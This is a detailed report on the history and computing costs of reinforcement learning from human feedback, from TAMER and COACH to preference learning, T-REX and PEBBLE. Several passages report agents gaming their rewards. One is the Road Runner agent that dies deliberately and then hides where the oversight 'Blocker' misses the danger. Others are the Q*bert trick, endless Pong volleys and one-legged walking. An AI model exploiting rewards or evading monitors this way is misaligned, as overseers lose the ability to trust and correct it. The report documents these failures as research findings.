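With C = 0.9 and two more "right" than "wrong" judgements, this is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Other researchers treated the feedback as a reward. TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, learns to predict the person's feedback and always chooses the action with the highest predicted feedback.

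MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed that people use the buttons in a third way, to reward improvement. They worked at Brown University, two other American universities and a company called Cogitai. They hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain squares. Each dog followed a fixed script. It behaved badly, acceptably or well in the first two rounds, depending on the group, and acceptably in the third, so all the participants judged the same first step in that round. On a scale from −50 to 50, they gave that step an average of 9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been acceptable and −10.8 if it had been good.

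In reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action measures how much better it is than what the agent usually does. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. If the agent almost always takes the action worth 1, the action worth 2 has an advantage of 2 − 1 = 1 and deserves praise. Once the agent has learned to take the action worth 3, the action worth 2 has an advantage of 2 − 3 = −1 and deserves criticism.

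A2C, the algorithm behind the 2017 Atari agents, estimates advantages from rewards and uses them to adjust the policy. COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), an algorithm by MacGlashan and colleagues, has a human trainer supply the advantage directly. A positive signal makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did about a fifth of a second earlier, which allows for the trainer's reaction time. The signal also affects earlier actions, but more weakly the older they are. A separate setting reaches much further back, so that the trainer can reward a whole sequence of actions.

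"Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback" tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. One of the authors trained it with a Nintendo Wii controller, giving signals of +1, +4 or −1. The robot learned to follow a pink ball, to hide from it, to keep a certain distance from it, to drive to a cylinder, and to go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. Each behaviour took less than two minutes to train, or at most about 3,600 decisions, including the time spent checking that it worked.

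As in the Stanford work, the researchers designed the features by hand. The software looked only for the colours of the two objects and reduced each image to 42 numbers (two colours × seven positions × three thresholds that indicate distance). With five actions, the policy had about 215 adjustable numbers. MacGlashan and colleagues do not report which computer they used or the number of button presses.

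TAMER learned only the three simplest behaviours on the same robot. It treats each signal as a target value, so a weak reward can undo what a strong one has taught. In one test, the trainer used many quick presses to reward the robot for standing still, and later used a single press. The single press lowered the predicted value of standing still below that of driving forward, so the robot started driving forward.

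The evidence for COACH on the robot is qualitative and comes from one expert trainer. COACH provably converges to a local optimum if people's feedback equals the advantage, but real people may give other kinds of feedback. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) later showed that a version with eligibility traces, which pass a signal back to earlier actions, does not always have this property. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH from hand-made features to raw pixels.

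### Fifteen minutes of Atari Bowling

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) appeared three months after the first company study. It added a neural network to TAMER and used live human feedback to train it on the Atari game Bowling. The researchers worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, Columbia University and the University of Texas at Austin.

To keep the learning problem small, the team trained a convolutional network before anyone gave feedback, using only recordings of random play. It learned to compress the screen into 100 numbers from which a second network could reconstruct it. The team then froze the compressing network's 76,035 weights. The person's feedback trained only a small network on top, with two layers of 16 units and one output for each of the game's four actions. This small network has 100 × 16 + 16 × 16 + 16 × 4 = 1,920 weights.

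Deep TAMER has a larger network than the 2017 reward model, but had to train only about 2.5% of it on human feedback.

The second decision was to avoid reinforcement learning. The agent picked whichever action it expected the person to like most, without adding up future rewards. This works if people judge an action by what it will lead to, because the prediction then plays the same role as the estimates in Q-learning. People respond with a delay, so the software applied each piece of feedback to everything the agent had done between about 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier. It also stored all the feedback and trained on it again every ten steps.

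Nine people each played two games, practised for ten minutes, and then trained an agent for 15 minutes. At 20 steps a second, a session contained 18,000 steps. People gave a signal about every 25 steps, or about 720 in total, close to the paper's figure of about 1,000. On average, the agents overtook their trainers after seven minutes. After 15 minutes they had also overtaken a professional game tester and DQfD, which had held the best result on this game. Six of the nine agents beat their own trainer, and the other three did about as well.

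Even after days of training, several ordinary deep reinforcement learning algorithms score only 35 to 70 points out of 270 at Bowling, probably because rewards come so rarely. The game is excellent for live feedback because a person can see at once that the ball is heading the right way. The team explains that it tested only this game, with very few settings, because human trainers are hard to find. For this method, the supply of trainers limited the size of the study more than computing power did.

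Warnell and colleagues write that the method of Christiano and colleagues needs about 10 million steps in a simulator while the person is giving feedback, which requires "extremely powerful hardware", whereas Deep TAMER runs on standard hardware such as a consumer laptop. They don't specify the computer they used. The older method did use far more computing, since an Atari agent in 2017 took 50 million steps, about 2,800 times as many as in a Deep TAMER session. But "extremely powerful" is an exaggeration, because anyone could rent the hardware for about $25 a day. Their point about simulators is stronger, because a physical robot cannot practise for 926 hours in the background while its trainer labels clips.

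### A human overseer for deep reinforcement learning

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) came closest to the company studies in its use of computing. Three of its four authors were at Oxford and one was at Stanford. They wanted an agent to learn a game without ever making certain mistakes, which they called catastrophes. The agent kept the game's own reward, and a person's only job was to prevent these mistakes.

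A person watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Two of the authors took this role. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the person replaced its action with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. These decisions then trained a small convolutional network, the Blocker, to do the same job. The Blocker took over for the rest of the training, which lasted 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

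There were no catastrophes in Pong, where the agent had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen, or in Space Invaders, where it had to avoid shooting its own defences. In Road Runner, where it had to avoid dying on the first level, the Blocker reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but couldn't prevent them all.

Road Runner has a known loophole that lets an agent score more by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. An earlier Blocker prevented this for 16 million frames, but then the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for its enemy to kill it. The Blocker failed to detect the danger there, presumably because the corner looked unlike the rest of the game. The Oxford team found some errors among the 20,000 labelled frames, corrected them in 20 minutes and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate to a twentieth of its previous level.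 A year later, Ibarz and colleagues saw much the same kind of failure when they froze their reward models.

The team also worked out when their method would become too expensive. The human time is the time per frame, times the number of frames for each catastrophe, times the number of catastrophes that the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong this was

0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds

or about 4.4 hours, much the same as the labelling for an Atari run in 2017. But the agent soon learned to avoid catastrophes, and they became much rarer, about one in every 100,000 frames. If they had been that rare from the start, the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge the authors estimate at least a year.

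Saunders and colleagues describe their networks in detail but name no hardware. They used published code from OpenAI for the agents, and their training times are typical for Atari. They report averages and error bars for agents with the Blocker, with penalties alone and with no oversight. If they ran each set-up with three seeds on each of three games, the 27 runs would cost $675 at $25 a run, though the number of seeds is a guess. A university group with outside grants could evidently train deep reinforcement-learning agents on Atari with a person in the loop.

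### The studies side by side

The table shows the four contemporary projects above and the two company studies. The numbers of weights are calculated from the published descriptions.

| Study | What the feedback trained | Tasks | Amount of feedback | Who gave it | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bıyık and Sadigh | Linear reward | Five simulated tasks and an abstract system | Comparisons in batches of ten | Simulated users, then people | 1,000 weight samples, 500,000 candidate questions |
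| MacGlashan and colleagues | Linear policy, about 215 weights | Five behaviours on a real robot | Under two minutes per behaviour | One author | No computer specified |
| Warnell and colleagues | Small network, 1,920 weights, on a frozen one | Atari Bowling | 15 minutes, about 1,000 signals | Nine trainers | Computer not specified, laptop said to be enough |
| Saunders and colleagues | Network that blocks actions | Three Atari games | About 4.5 hours | Two authors | No hardware named, 12–24 hours per run |
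| Christiano and colleagues | Three reward models, 64,384 weights each on Atari | Seven Atari games, eight simulated robot tasks | 5,500 labels per game, 700 per robot task | Mostly contractors, and software | 16 CPUs and one GPU for about a day per Atari run |
| Ibarz and colleagues | One reward model, 64,384 weights | Nine Atari games | Up to 6,800 labels, plus 12–84 minutes of play | Mostly software, and contractors | No hardware named, about ten days per run (inferred) |

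The amounts of feedback aren't directly comparable. Comparing two clips takes three to five seconds and gives at most one bit of information. Pressing a button takes a moment, but the person has to watch continuously. A linear reward also starts with the knowledge its designer built into the features.

### What the academic methods did better

The Stanford method gets more information from each answer, and its 1,000 samples show which features are still uncertain and which questions would settle them. The 2017 study measured uncertainty much more crudely, with three reward models. Christiano and colleagues call their rule for choosing clips "a crude approximation" and say it would be better to use the expected value of an answer, as Akrour's team had done in 2012. On some tasks their rule did worse than choosing at random, and the 2018 team abandoned it. But with 64,000 weights, nobody had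 a practical way to do the exact calculation. Bıyık and Sadigh point out that deep reinforcement learning can increase the number of questions a method needs.

Academic researchers also paid more attention to the people giving feedback. Nine trainers used Deep TAMER on the same game, so Warnell and colleagues could show how much the result depended on the trainer. In both company studies, each result with human labels comes from a single run. The Mechanical Turk experiment examined how people give feedback before any agent learned from it. In the 2018 study, labellers' attempts to encourage exploration backfired, which shows why it matters how people give feedback. Ibarz and colleagues acknowledge that the effect was not new and cite MacGlashan and colleagues, who had already argued that people are bad at this kind of encouragement.

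The two communities knew each other's work. The 2017 team thanked Owain Evans of the Oxford team for reading a draft, and the Oxford team thanked Jan Leike of DeepMind for comments on theirs.

The academic groups' clearest advantage was their work with real robots. The TurtleBot learned from a noisy camera in real time, without a simulator. In 2011, Patrick Pilarski and colleagues had used human feedback to train the controller of a prosthetic arm. Both company studies used only simulated environments, where an agent can fall repeatedly without damaging hardware.

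Agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge, but a different kind of human guidance helped. Hoang Le and colleagues (2018) divided the game into goals, such as reaching a certain place. A person told the agent which goal to pursue next, and the agent learned by trial and error how to reach it. According to Zhang and colleagues, this method needed substantially less data than ordinary imitation.

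With live feedback, the agent learns only while someone is watching, and more computing doesn't remove that limit. Christiano and colleagues raise this objection to COACH and to Pilarski's work, and it applies to Deep TAMER as well. If a 2017 Atari agent had needed a signal every 25 steps for all 50 million steps, a person would have had to press a button two million times over 926 hours. For the reward model, 5,500 labels were enough because it could keep scoring the agent after the labellers had stopped. This also made the long training run, and the computing it required, possible.

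## Could people outside the laboratories repeat or extend the results?

Within about a year of the 2017 paper, one person repeated part of its Atari work in his spare time, spending about $850 and using a university cluster. University groups then extended the method, in some cases on a single GPU, and by 2026 preference-learning experiments on simulated robots took only hours on one machine. None of these projects repeated the full set of games, conditions and seeds. Most of the later ones relied mainly on synthetic labels, which made them cheap but left it uncertain how well the methods work with people.

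### A side project in 2018

Matthew Rahtz reproduced the 2017 method and described the experience in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018). He planned to spend three months on it and took about eight. He got three tasks to work:

- In a toy task of his own, the agent learned from synthetic labels to move a dot to the centre of a square.
- In Pong, it learned from synthetic labels to beat the computer.
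- In Enduro, it learned from human labels to keep level with the other cars.

The Enduro task is one of the three behaviours that the original team taught without a reward function. Rahtz's version took about two and a half hours on a machine with eight CPU cores and a GPU. He spent an hour collecting 500 labels on random play, half an hour training the reward model on them, and another hour training the policy while more labels came in. With labels saved from an earlier run, the process took half an hour, so most of the time went on labelling. Rahtz made the task easier by ending each game before the weather changed, because changes in the background had confused the original agent. He also noted that the labels covered nearly every position a car could have on the road, so the reward model may have memorised examples instead of learning a general rule.

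Rahtz's Pong agent learned from preferences in about 13 hours on 16 CPU cores without a GPU, training for 20 million steps at about 430 a second. The 2017 machine, which had a K80 GPU, ran about 580 steps a second. The set-ups differ, since Rahtz used one reward model instead of three, but his timing supports the idea that the GPU was idle for most of the day-long run. At his speed, 50 million steps would take 32.5 hours and cost $24.70 at the list price of $0.76 an hour for 16 cores. That is almost exactly what Christiano and colleagues paid for a run with a GPU.

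### What the project cost

Rahtz rented machines from Google and from FloydHub, a cloud service for machine learning. He also used his university's cluster, which had only CPUs.

| Source | Computing used | Price paid |
|---|---|---|
| Google Compute Engine | 150 GPU-hours and 7,700 core-hours | $650 |
| FloydHub | 292 GPU-hours | $200 |
| University cluster | 1,500 hours on 4 to 16 cores | None |

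The cluster figure is in clock hours, which works out to between 6,000 and 24,000 core-hours (a core-hour is one CPU core working for one hour). At Google's list price of about $0.0475 per core-hour, that time would have cost $285 to $1,140 to rent. Without access to a university's cluster, the project would have cost about $1,100 to $2,000 in total.

One successful run of each task cost about $14 altogether at the prices of the time: $10 for Pong, $3 for Enduro and $1 for the dot. Rahtz spent about 60 times as much on the whole project, not counting the cluster. Nearly all of the difference went on failed runs, tests of possible fixes, and repeats.

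In 2018, Google's Colaboratory service offered anyone free use of a K80 GPU. It limited session length and stopped the code when the user closed the browser, so it suited short tests better than overnight training.

### Where the eight months went

Rahtz found that debugging took much longer than writing the code. Getting even a supposedly simple environment to work took four times as long as the first implementation.

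The worst bug was in normalisation, which means rescaling numbers to a standard range before a network uses them. The program sent the agent's screens to two training processes, one for the policy and one for the reward model, and Rahtz had forgotten to normalise them for the reward model. The program also normalised the predicted rewards incorrectly. Training failed for a couple of months while he looked for the cause.

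The fault was hard to find because the reward model passed the obvious test of predicting the labels accurately. He got a clue from another experiment, when giving the network the difference between successive frames improved performance far more than he expected. Subtracting one frame from the next sets the unchanging background to zero, which partly made up for the missing normalisation.

Another fault was that dropout should switch off the same network units for both clips in a comparison, but his program chose them separately for each clip. When he corrected this, training stopped working altogether, although the reward model's accuracy looked the same as before.

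Training a Pong agent with 16 parallel workers took about ten hours, or 160 core-hours. When runs are this slow, trying the first idea that comes to mind can waste a week. Rahtz made faster progress once he kept detailed notes and sometimes spent several days thinking before starting another run.

Near the end, he reran the dot task three times with settings that had worked before, and only one run succeeded. If a set-up works one time in three, a person who tests a correct program three times has a (2/3)³, or about 30%, chance of seeing every run fail and concluding that the program is broken. A single success is equally poor evidence that a change has helped.

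A ten-hour run cost about $5 on FloydHub, so testing an idea with three seeds cost about $15. Rahtz says OpenAI's scholarship programme gave its students $25,000 of cloud credit, and thinks that is probably about what a person needs to stop worrying about compute. That amount would pay for 1,000 of the original Atari runs.

His difficulties were typical of the field. Peter Henderson and colleagues warned in *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018) that reproducing the best published results was "seldom straightforward", because the environments and training methods involve chance.

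### What he did not repeat

Rahtz aimed to get the method working, so he did not repeat the study. He left out five of the seven Atari games and all eight robot tasks. In Enduro he trained the agent to keep level with traffic rather than maximise its score, so Pong is the only standard benchmark in his results. He did not compare different numbers of labels, repeat the ablations or publish averages over several seeds. At $25 each, the original paper's 195 Atari runs would have cost about $4,900, nearly six times his total spending.

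He also simplified the method. According to the guide to a later version of his code, he used only dropout to prevent overfitting, requested labels at a constant rate, used one reward model with randomly chosen clips, and omitted the allowance for random answers. In early tests, choosing clips at random had seemed to succeed more often than choosing those on which several reward models disagreed.

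The simplified method was therefore enough for Pong and one behaviour in Enduro, but might not have been for harder games such as Q\*bert, where the original team also struggled.

### From a side project to a research tool

The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, adapted the code for its own experiments. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the Berkeley copy to November 2019 and its last update to July 2021. Cody Wild did most of the restructuring in spring 2020.

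Rahtz's program could run only his three tasks, and only with its built-in version of A2C. Wild turned it into a wrapper, a layer of software between the agent and its environment. The wrapper passes on the screens and actions but can replace the environment's reward with the reward model's prediction. The agent needs no changes, so researchers can combine the wrapper with any reinforcement-learning algorithm that uses the standard interface, and with any environment that produces images.

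The Berkeley version also lets users run the stages separately. They can collect labels now and train a reward model later, or load a trained reward model and use it without further labels. They can also start from a policy already trained by imitation.

According to the Berkeley guide, Rahtz wrote most of the code in every file except the wrapper, so the group avoided much of the work that had taken him eight months. Few others seem to have used the group's version. Ecosyste.ms lists 31 users who bookmarked it and seven who made their own copies. The Berkeley robotics researchers who developed PEBBLE, described below, wrote their own version of the 2017 method instead.

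### Learning from a ranked list

Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and a co-author at the Japanese company Preferred Networks found a way to avoid labelling during training. Their method, T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation), was introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019). It starts with 12 recorded episodes of a game, ranked from worst to best, and learns a reward that explains the ranking. The aim is to train a new agent that plays better than the best of these episodes.

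Twelve episodes form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs. The software cuts these into 6,000 pairs of shorter clips and always labels the clip from the higher-ranked episode as better. Some of these labels are wrong, since a good episode can contain a bad moment. The clip from the better episode also never starts earlier in its episode than the other clip does, which encourages the reward model to give higher rewards for progress through the game. The reward model has the same layers as the one in the 2018 DeepMind-led study, and the team fitted it with the same Bradley-Terry formula.

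The reward model then stays fixed, and the agent trains on its predictions for 50 million frames (12.5 million agent steps), a quarter as many as in the company studies. The team ran everything on an NVIDIA TITAN V GPU with nine parallel workers. For reinforcement learning, they used the PPO (proximal policy optimization) algorithm from OpenAI's Baselines collection with default settings.

The table compares the results with those of the 2018 agents, which had human demonstrations and thousands of synthetic labels.

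| Game | Best episode given to T-REX | T-REX, correct ranking | T-REX, human ranking | 2018 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 85 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 3 | 35,000 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 19 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 500 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | Not tested |

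With correct rankings, T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of the eight games. It also beat the 2018 agents in three of the seven games on which both were tested, although the demonstrations used to train the 2018 agents were on average 38 times better.

These results are weaker than they look. The scores come from the best of three seeds, while the 2018 scores are averages. If a method worked on only one seed in three, the best of three would still look good 70% of the time. The Q\*bert score also comes from a repeatable trick, luring an enemy off the edge of the board, that did not appear in the demonstrations, and the learned reward matched the real one poorly in this game. In Pong, the agent tended to play long games without a clear winner, much like the 2017 agent that learned to play endless volleys.

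T-REX failed completely in Hero, one of the three games in which frozen reward models had hurt performance most in 2018. When trained on recordings of human beginners, it also scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, another of the three. It did better with beginners' recordings of Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, where it scored higher than the best recording in each game.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk provided the human rankings by watching pairs of episodes. The team collected six judgements on each pair and used the majority answer. These answers agreed with the true scores in only 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, but T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five games. It did well on BeamRider with 63% agreement and badly on Pong with 80%, so the accuracy of the rankings alone did not decide the outcome.

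If each result took three runs, the two main experiments and the one with human recordings took 24 + 24 + 15 = 63 runs. Each run had a quarter as much play as a 2017 run, so all 63 would have cost roughly $390 at the 2017 rate. That excludes the competing methods the team tested and the agents that produced the demonstrations. Two years after the first study, a university group could produce new results on Atari with a few hundred dollars of computing.

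### Fewer steps for simulated robots

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), from Berkeley, reduced both the number of labels and the amount of practice that simulated robots needed. The 2017 algorithms were on-policy, meaning they learned only from the current policy's behaviour. PEBBLE instead uses soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm that reuses stored experience, as DQfD does.

The 2018 Atari team had kept the rewards for stored steps up to date by scoring each batch again when the agent trained on it. PEBBLE instead gives every stored step a new reward after each update of the reward model. This is cheap for robots because the networks are small. Ignoring the small first and last layers, scoring 200,000 stored steps with three reward models takes

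200,000 × 3 × 2 × 256 × 256 = 7.9 × 10¹⁰ multiply-adds

which a K80 GPU could do in well under a second at full speed.

PEBBLE also lets the agent explore before anyone labels any clips. An untrained robot mostly twitches, and a person learns little from comparing two clips of twitching. For the first 10,000 steps, PEBBLE therefore rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. The reward is the logarithm of the distance from the current state to its k-th nearest neighbour among the stored states. The agent soon moves in more varied ways, which are easier to judge.

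In tests on three walking and running tasks, with ten runs per result, PEBBLE did as well with 1,400 synthetic labels as the same algorithm trained on the true reward. A version of the 2017 method, updated to use PPO, did worse than PPO trained on the true reward, even with more labels than PEBBLE. On the Walker and Cheetah tasks, PEBBLE received 140 labels every 20,000 steps, so it had all 1,400 after about 200,000 steps. The 2017 backflip took an estimated 2.5 to 10 million steps.

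The researchers also labelled some clips themselves, spending at most an hour on each behaviour. They taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 labels, while the 2017 team had used about 900. In another test, a two-legged robot trained on the standard reward earned the maximum score while walking on one leg, but it walked on both when trained with 200 human labels. As in 2017, the evidence for the new behaviours is video, and the people giving the labels knew the system well.

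### What synthetic labels made cheap

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark from the same university, shows how synthetic labels changed this kind of research. The team compared PEBBLE with the updated 2017 method on two walking and two manipulation tasks, and ran all the experiments on eight CPU cores and a GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming graphics card on sale since 2017.

The benchmark replaces people with six simulated teachers. One always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. Each of the others imitates one human habit: answering with some randomness, choosing the wrong clip 10% of the time, skipping pairs in which neither clip is good, calling similar clips equal, or giving more weight to the end of a clip. This last teacher multiplies the reward by 0.9 for every step further back in time, so the final ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the weight.

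If B-Pref tested both methods with all six teachers on all four tasks, ten times each, it made 2 × 6 × 4 × 10 = 480 runs. If each walking run used 1,000 labels and each manipulation run 10,000, which are typical of the paper's budgets, the runs would have needed 2.64 million labels. At the 3.6 seconds per label that the 2017 paper implies, people would have spent 2,640 hours labelling, at a cost of about $19,000. This estimate supports B-Pref's claim that using people would make it hard to test new algorithms quickly.

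Smaller studies may have been able to afford human labels. For PEBBLE's three walking and running tasks, labelling ten runs of each at 1,400 labels per run would have taken 42 hours, or about $300 at minimum wage. Some runs of its manipulation tasks used up to 50,000 labels. A person would need 50 hours to label one run of that size, and 500 hours to label ten. Researchers who use synthetic labels can call a method feedback-efficient even when it needs more labels than most people would have the patience to provide.

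### What they left untested

Both methods often did badly when the simulated teacher made mistakes or answered with some randomness. In the team's tests, the allowance for random answers that both company studies had used helped only slightly.

Real labellers may make more mistakes than the benchmark includes. In the T-REX study, the majority vote of Mechanical Turk workers disagreed with the true scores in 12% to 41% of pairs. The workers judged long episodes of games they hadn't played, so trained labellers with short clips would probably make fewer mistakes.

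Human mistakes can also follow a pattern, which makes them harder to simulate than random ones. In the 2018 study, people tended to reward hitting the ball in Pong and Breakout more than scoring. Random mistakes tend to cancel out as more labels are collected, but more labels from the same people would not correct this habit. Researchers could build the habit into a simulated teacher, but only after someone had noticed it in real people.

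Synthetic labels also test only whether a method recovers a known reward, not whether it can teach a task like the backflip. B-Pref gives the agent numbers such as joint positions instead of images, so its results have little bearing on Atari, where the reward model must learn to recognise objects from pixels.

### What similar work cost in 2025 and 2026

Experiments with simulated control tasks have become very cheap. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strongly a person prefers one option over another, included 240 reward models and 240 agents trained with them. Each agent took about an hour on two CPU cores, and each reward model took half an hour, with four sharing a GPU. The total of about 480 core-hours and 30 GPU-hours would cost about $113, or less than 50 cents per agent, at the older price of $0.0475 per core-hour and an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. Training the 20 earlier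 agents that supplied the clips would add little.

*LEMUR* (2026) deals with two people who want different things from the same agent. In one set-up, one simulated teacher favours a hopping robot moving forward and the other gives more weight to how high it jumps. A run takes three to five hours on average with 12 CPUs and one A100 or L40 GPU. At the same assumed prices, this costs between $11 and $18, not far below the $25 for a 2017 Atari run. In the test with people, each of the two teachers answered 200 questions in eight sessions, and the agent trained for 60,000 steps after each session.

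Neither study used Atari screens, so the best evidence for how much compute Atari runs need comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024), Clark, Towers and colleagues at the University of Southampton trained agents for 200 million frames in less than 12 hours on a high-end desktop PC. Their agent, BTR, builds on DeepMind's Rainbow and had a typical score of 7.4 on a scale where 1 is human level, compared with 1.9 for Rainbow.

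A preference experiment would also need a reward model. The one in the 2018 study took about 5.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per run, which would add about an hour and a half to each run if a modern GPU managed 10 trillion operations a second. If someone adapted BTR to use demonstrations, a run might then take 14 hours instead of 250. At that rate, the 342 main runs of the 2018 study would take about 200 days on one desktop, compared with almost ten years on one machine for the original runs.

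Large comparisons are still slow. Clark and colleagues tested BTR on 60 games with four seeds. At 12 hours each, these 240 runs would take 120 days on one PC. To find out which parts of BTR mattered, the team used only five games because testing on all 60 would have taken too many resources.

### Faster machines or better methods?

Running 200 million frames now takes a tenth to a twentieth of the time it took in 2017, and the figures for Rainbow help explain why.

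| Agent and machine | Training time |
|---|---|
| Rainbow on DeepMind's GPU, 2017 | About 240 hours |
| Rainbow on a P100 GPU, as estimated by Castro | About 120 hours |
| Rainbow, as timed for *Beyond The Rainbow* | 35 hours |
| BTR on a high-end desktop | Under 12 hours |

The same algorithm became three to seven times faster, thanks to newer hardware and probably better software. BTR made training another three times faster and raised the scores. If its advantage over Rainbow had been the same on older machines, BTR would have taken about 40 to 80 hours in 2017. This estimate is rough because BTR's larger network might have run slowly on an old GPU.

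BTR saves time mainly by playing 64 copies of a game at once. After each copy has moved once, it trains on a batch of 256 stored steps. Over 50 million steps, it makes about 780,000 updates, compared with 12.5 million in Rainbow. A2C already played 16 copies at once in 2017, but combining parallel play with stored experience and still reaching high scores required several later improvements. The most important was a larger image network.

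Robot experiments show the effect of better methods more clearly, because B-Pref used a graphics card from 2017. That card was already available when the first preference study appeared, but PEBBLE did not exist yet, and soft actor-critic was not published until 2018.

Later researchers also benefited from knowing that the method could work, which settings to start from and which parts they could leave out. The Austin team used OpenAI's PPO code without changing its settings, and the Berkeley team started from published code too. The cost of their experiments is therefore a poor basis for estimating what the first study would have cost a university.

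Rahtz's project is better evidence because he worked within a year of the paper, with the same type of GPU and a similar algorithm. But he too had a published design to follow. When his agent failed, he could assume his program contained a mistake and keep looking for it, whereas the original team also had to consider that the idea itself might not work.

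## Was compute the reason that universities did not do it first?

Compute probably doesn't explain why universities did not do the 2017 study first, and it only partly explains why they did not do the 2018 one. By May 2017, a student in Norway and two colleagues could train Atari agents overnight on a desktop PC. Universities had people who could train deep reinforcement-learning agents and people who studied human preferences, but few who did both. The 2018 study, however, needed hundreds of ten-day runs, which were too many for most university groups.

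### What a university group could run

Until 2016, training an agent on Atari was slow. DeepMind's DQN (deep Q-network) algorithm took about eight days per game on a GPU. At that speed, the 195 Atari runs of the 2017 preference study would have taken one GPU more than four years. DeepMind's Gorila system cut the time to four days but used 130 machines.

*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) removed much of this barrier. Its algorithm, A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), ran on one machine with 16 CPU cores and no GPU. Each core plays its own copy of the game and sends its changes to a shared network without waiting for the others. Training is more stable because the copies are in different situations. After one day, A3C's average score over 57 games matched that of an improved DQN after eight days on a GPU, although its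 median score was lower. On simulated robots, A3C typically found good solutions within a few hours. The 2017 preference team used A2C, the version in which the copies wait for one another.

University researchers soon had faster ways to train game-playing agents. In *Efficient Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Clemente, Castejón and Chandra (2017) trained an A2C-type agent on 12 Atari games with a four-core desktop PC and a gaming graphics card. Clemente was a student at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology in Trondheim, and Castejón and Chandra worked at the telecoms company Telenor. In *Accelerated Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Stooke and Abbeel (2018), at Berkeley, trained agents several times faster still.

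| Study | Machine | Agent steps | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente and colleagues, May 2017 | 4 CPU cores, one GTX 980 Ti | 115 million | 12–15 hours |
| Christiano and colleagues, June 2017 | 16 CPUs, one K80 GPU | 50 million, plus three reward models | About a day |
| Stooke and Abbeel, March 2018 | 5 CPU cores, one P100 GPU | 50 million | 3.8 hours |
| Stooke and Abbeel, March 2018 | 40 CPU cores, eight P100 GPUs | 50 million | 35 minutes |

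The Norwegian desktop gives a good idea of what the 2017 study would have required from a small group. With the larger of the two networks that Clemente and colleagues tested, 50 million steps would take about 6.5 hours. The reward models need up to 15.6 × 10¹⁵ operations per run for training and scoring, which adds 4.3 hours if the graphics card manages a trillion operations a second. The 21 runs on the true reward don't need them. The total is

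195 × 6.5 hours + 174 × 4.3 hours = 2,016 hours

or 12 weeks on one desktop PC. The speed of the reward models is an assumption, and no real project keeps a machine busy all the time, but a university group could have done this.

Good software mattered as much as hardware. Daley and Amato (2021), in *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware*, cut a 200-million-frame DQN run from 25 hours to nine on a single GTX 1080, a gaming card from 2016. Four years after the first preference study, they still described the cost of repeating the whole set of original DQN experiments as an "immense barrier" for researchers without the latest hardware or a large cloud budget.

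University groups could also run hundreds of experiments with simulated robots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, from McGill University and Microsoft Maluuba, compared policy network designs across several algorithms and code libraries. The comparison covered 76 settings with five seeds each, for a total of 380 runs of 2 million steps. That is nearly as many runs as the 408 robot runs in the 2017 preference study.

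Some of this computing was free to the researchers. The McGill team thanks Amazon's research cloud credits programme, and NVIDIA donated the eight-GPU server that Stooke and Abbeel used. Not every group got such help, so these papers show what was possible at a well-connected university rather than what a typical department had.

### The laboratories' largest runs

The preference experiments used very little of the compute that the companies could afford. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), better known as "AI and Compute", measures training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The analysis estimates that training AlexNet, the image classifier that started the deep learning boom in 2012, took 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. Training AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, took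 300,000 times as much, or about 1,740 petaflop/s-days.

The figures for the preference experiments in the table below come from the earlier counts of operations, using the higher estimate for 2017.

| Training | Petaflop/s-days | AlphaGo Zero used this many times as much |
|---|---|---|
| One Atari run, 2017 preference study | 0.0002 | 8 million |
| One run, 2018 preference study | 0.0014 | 1.3 million |
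| AlexNet | 0.0058 | 300,000 |
| All 195 Atari runs, 2017 preference study | 0.044 | 40,000 |
| The first Transformer, Google's 2017 translation network | 0.089 | 20,000 |
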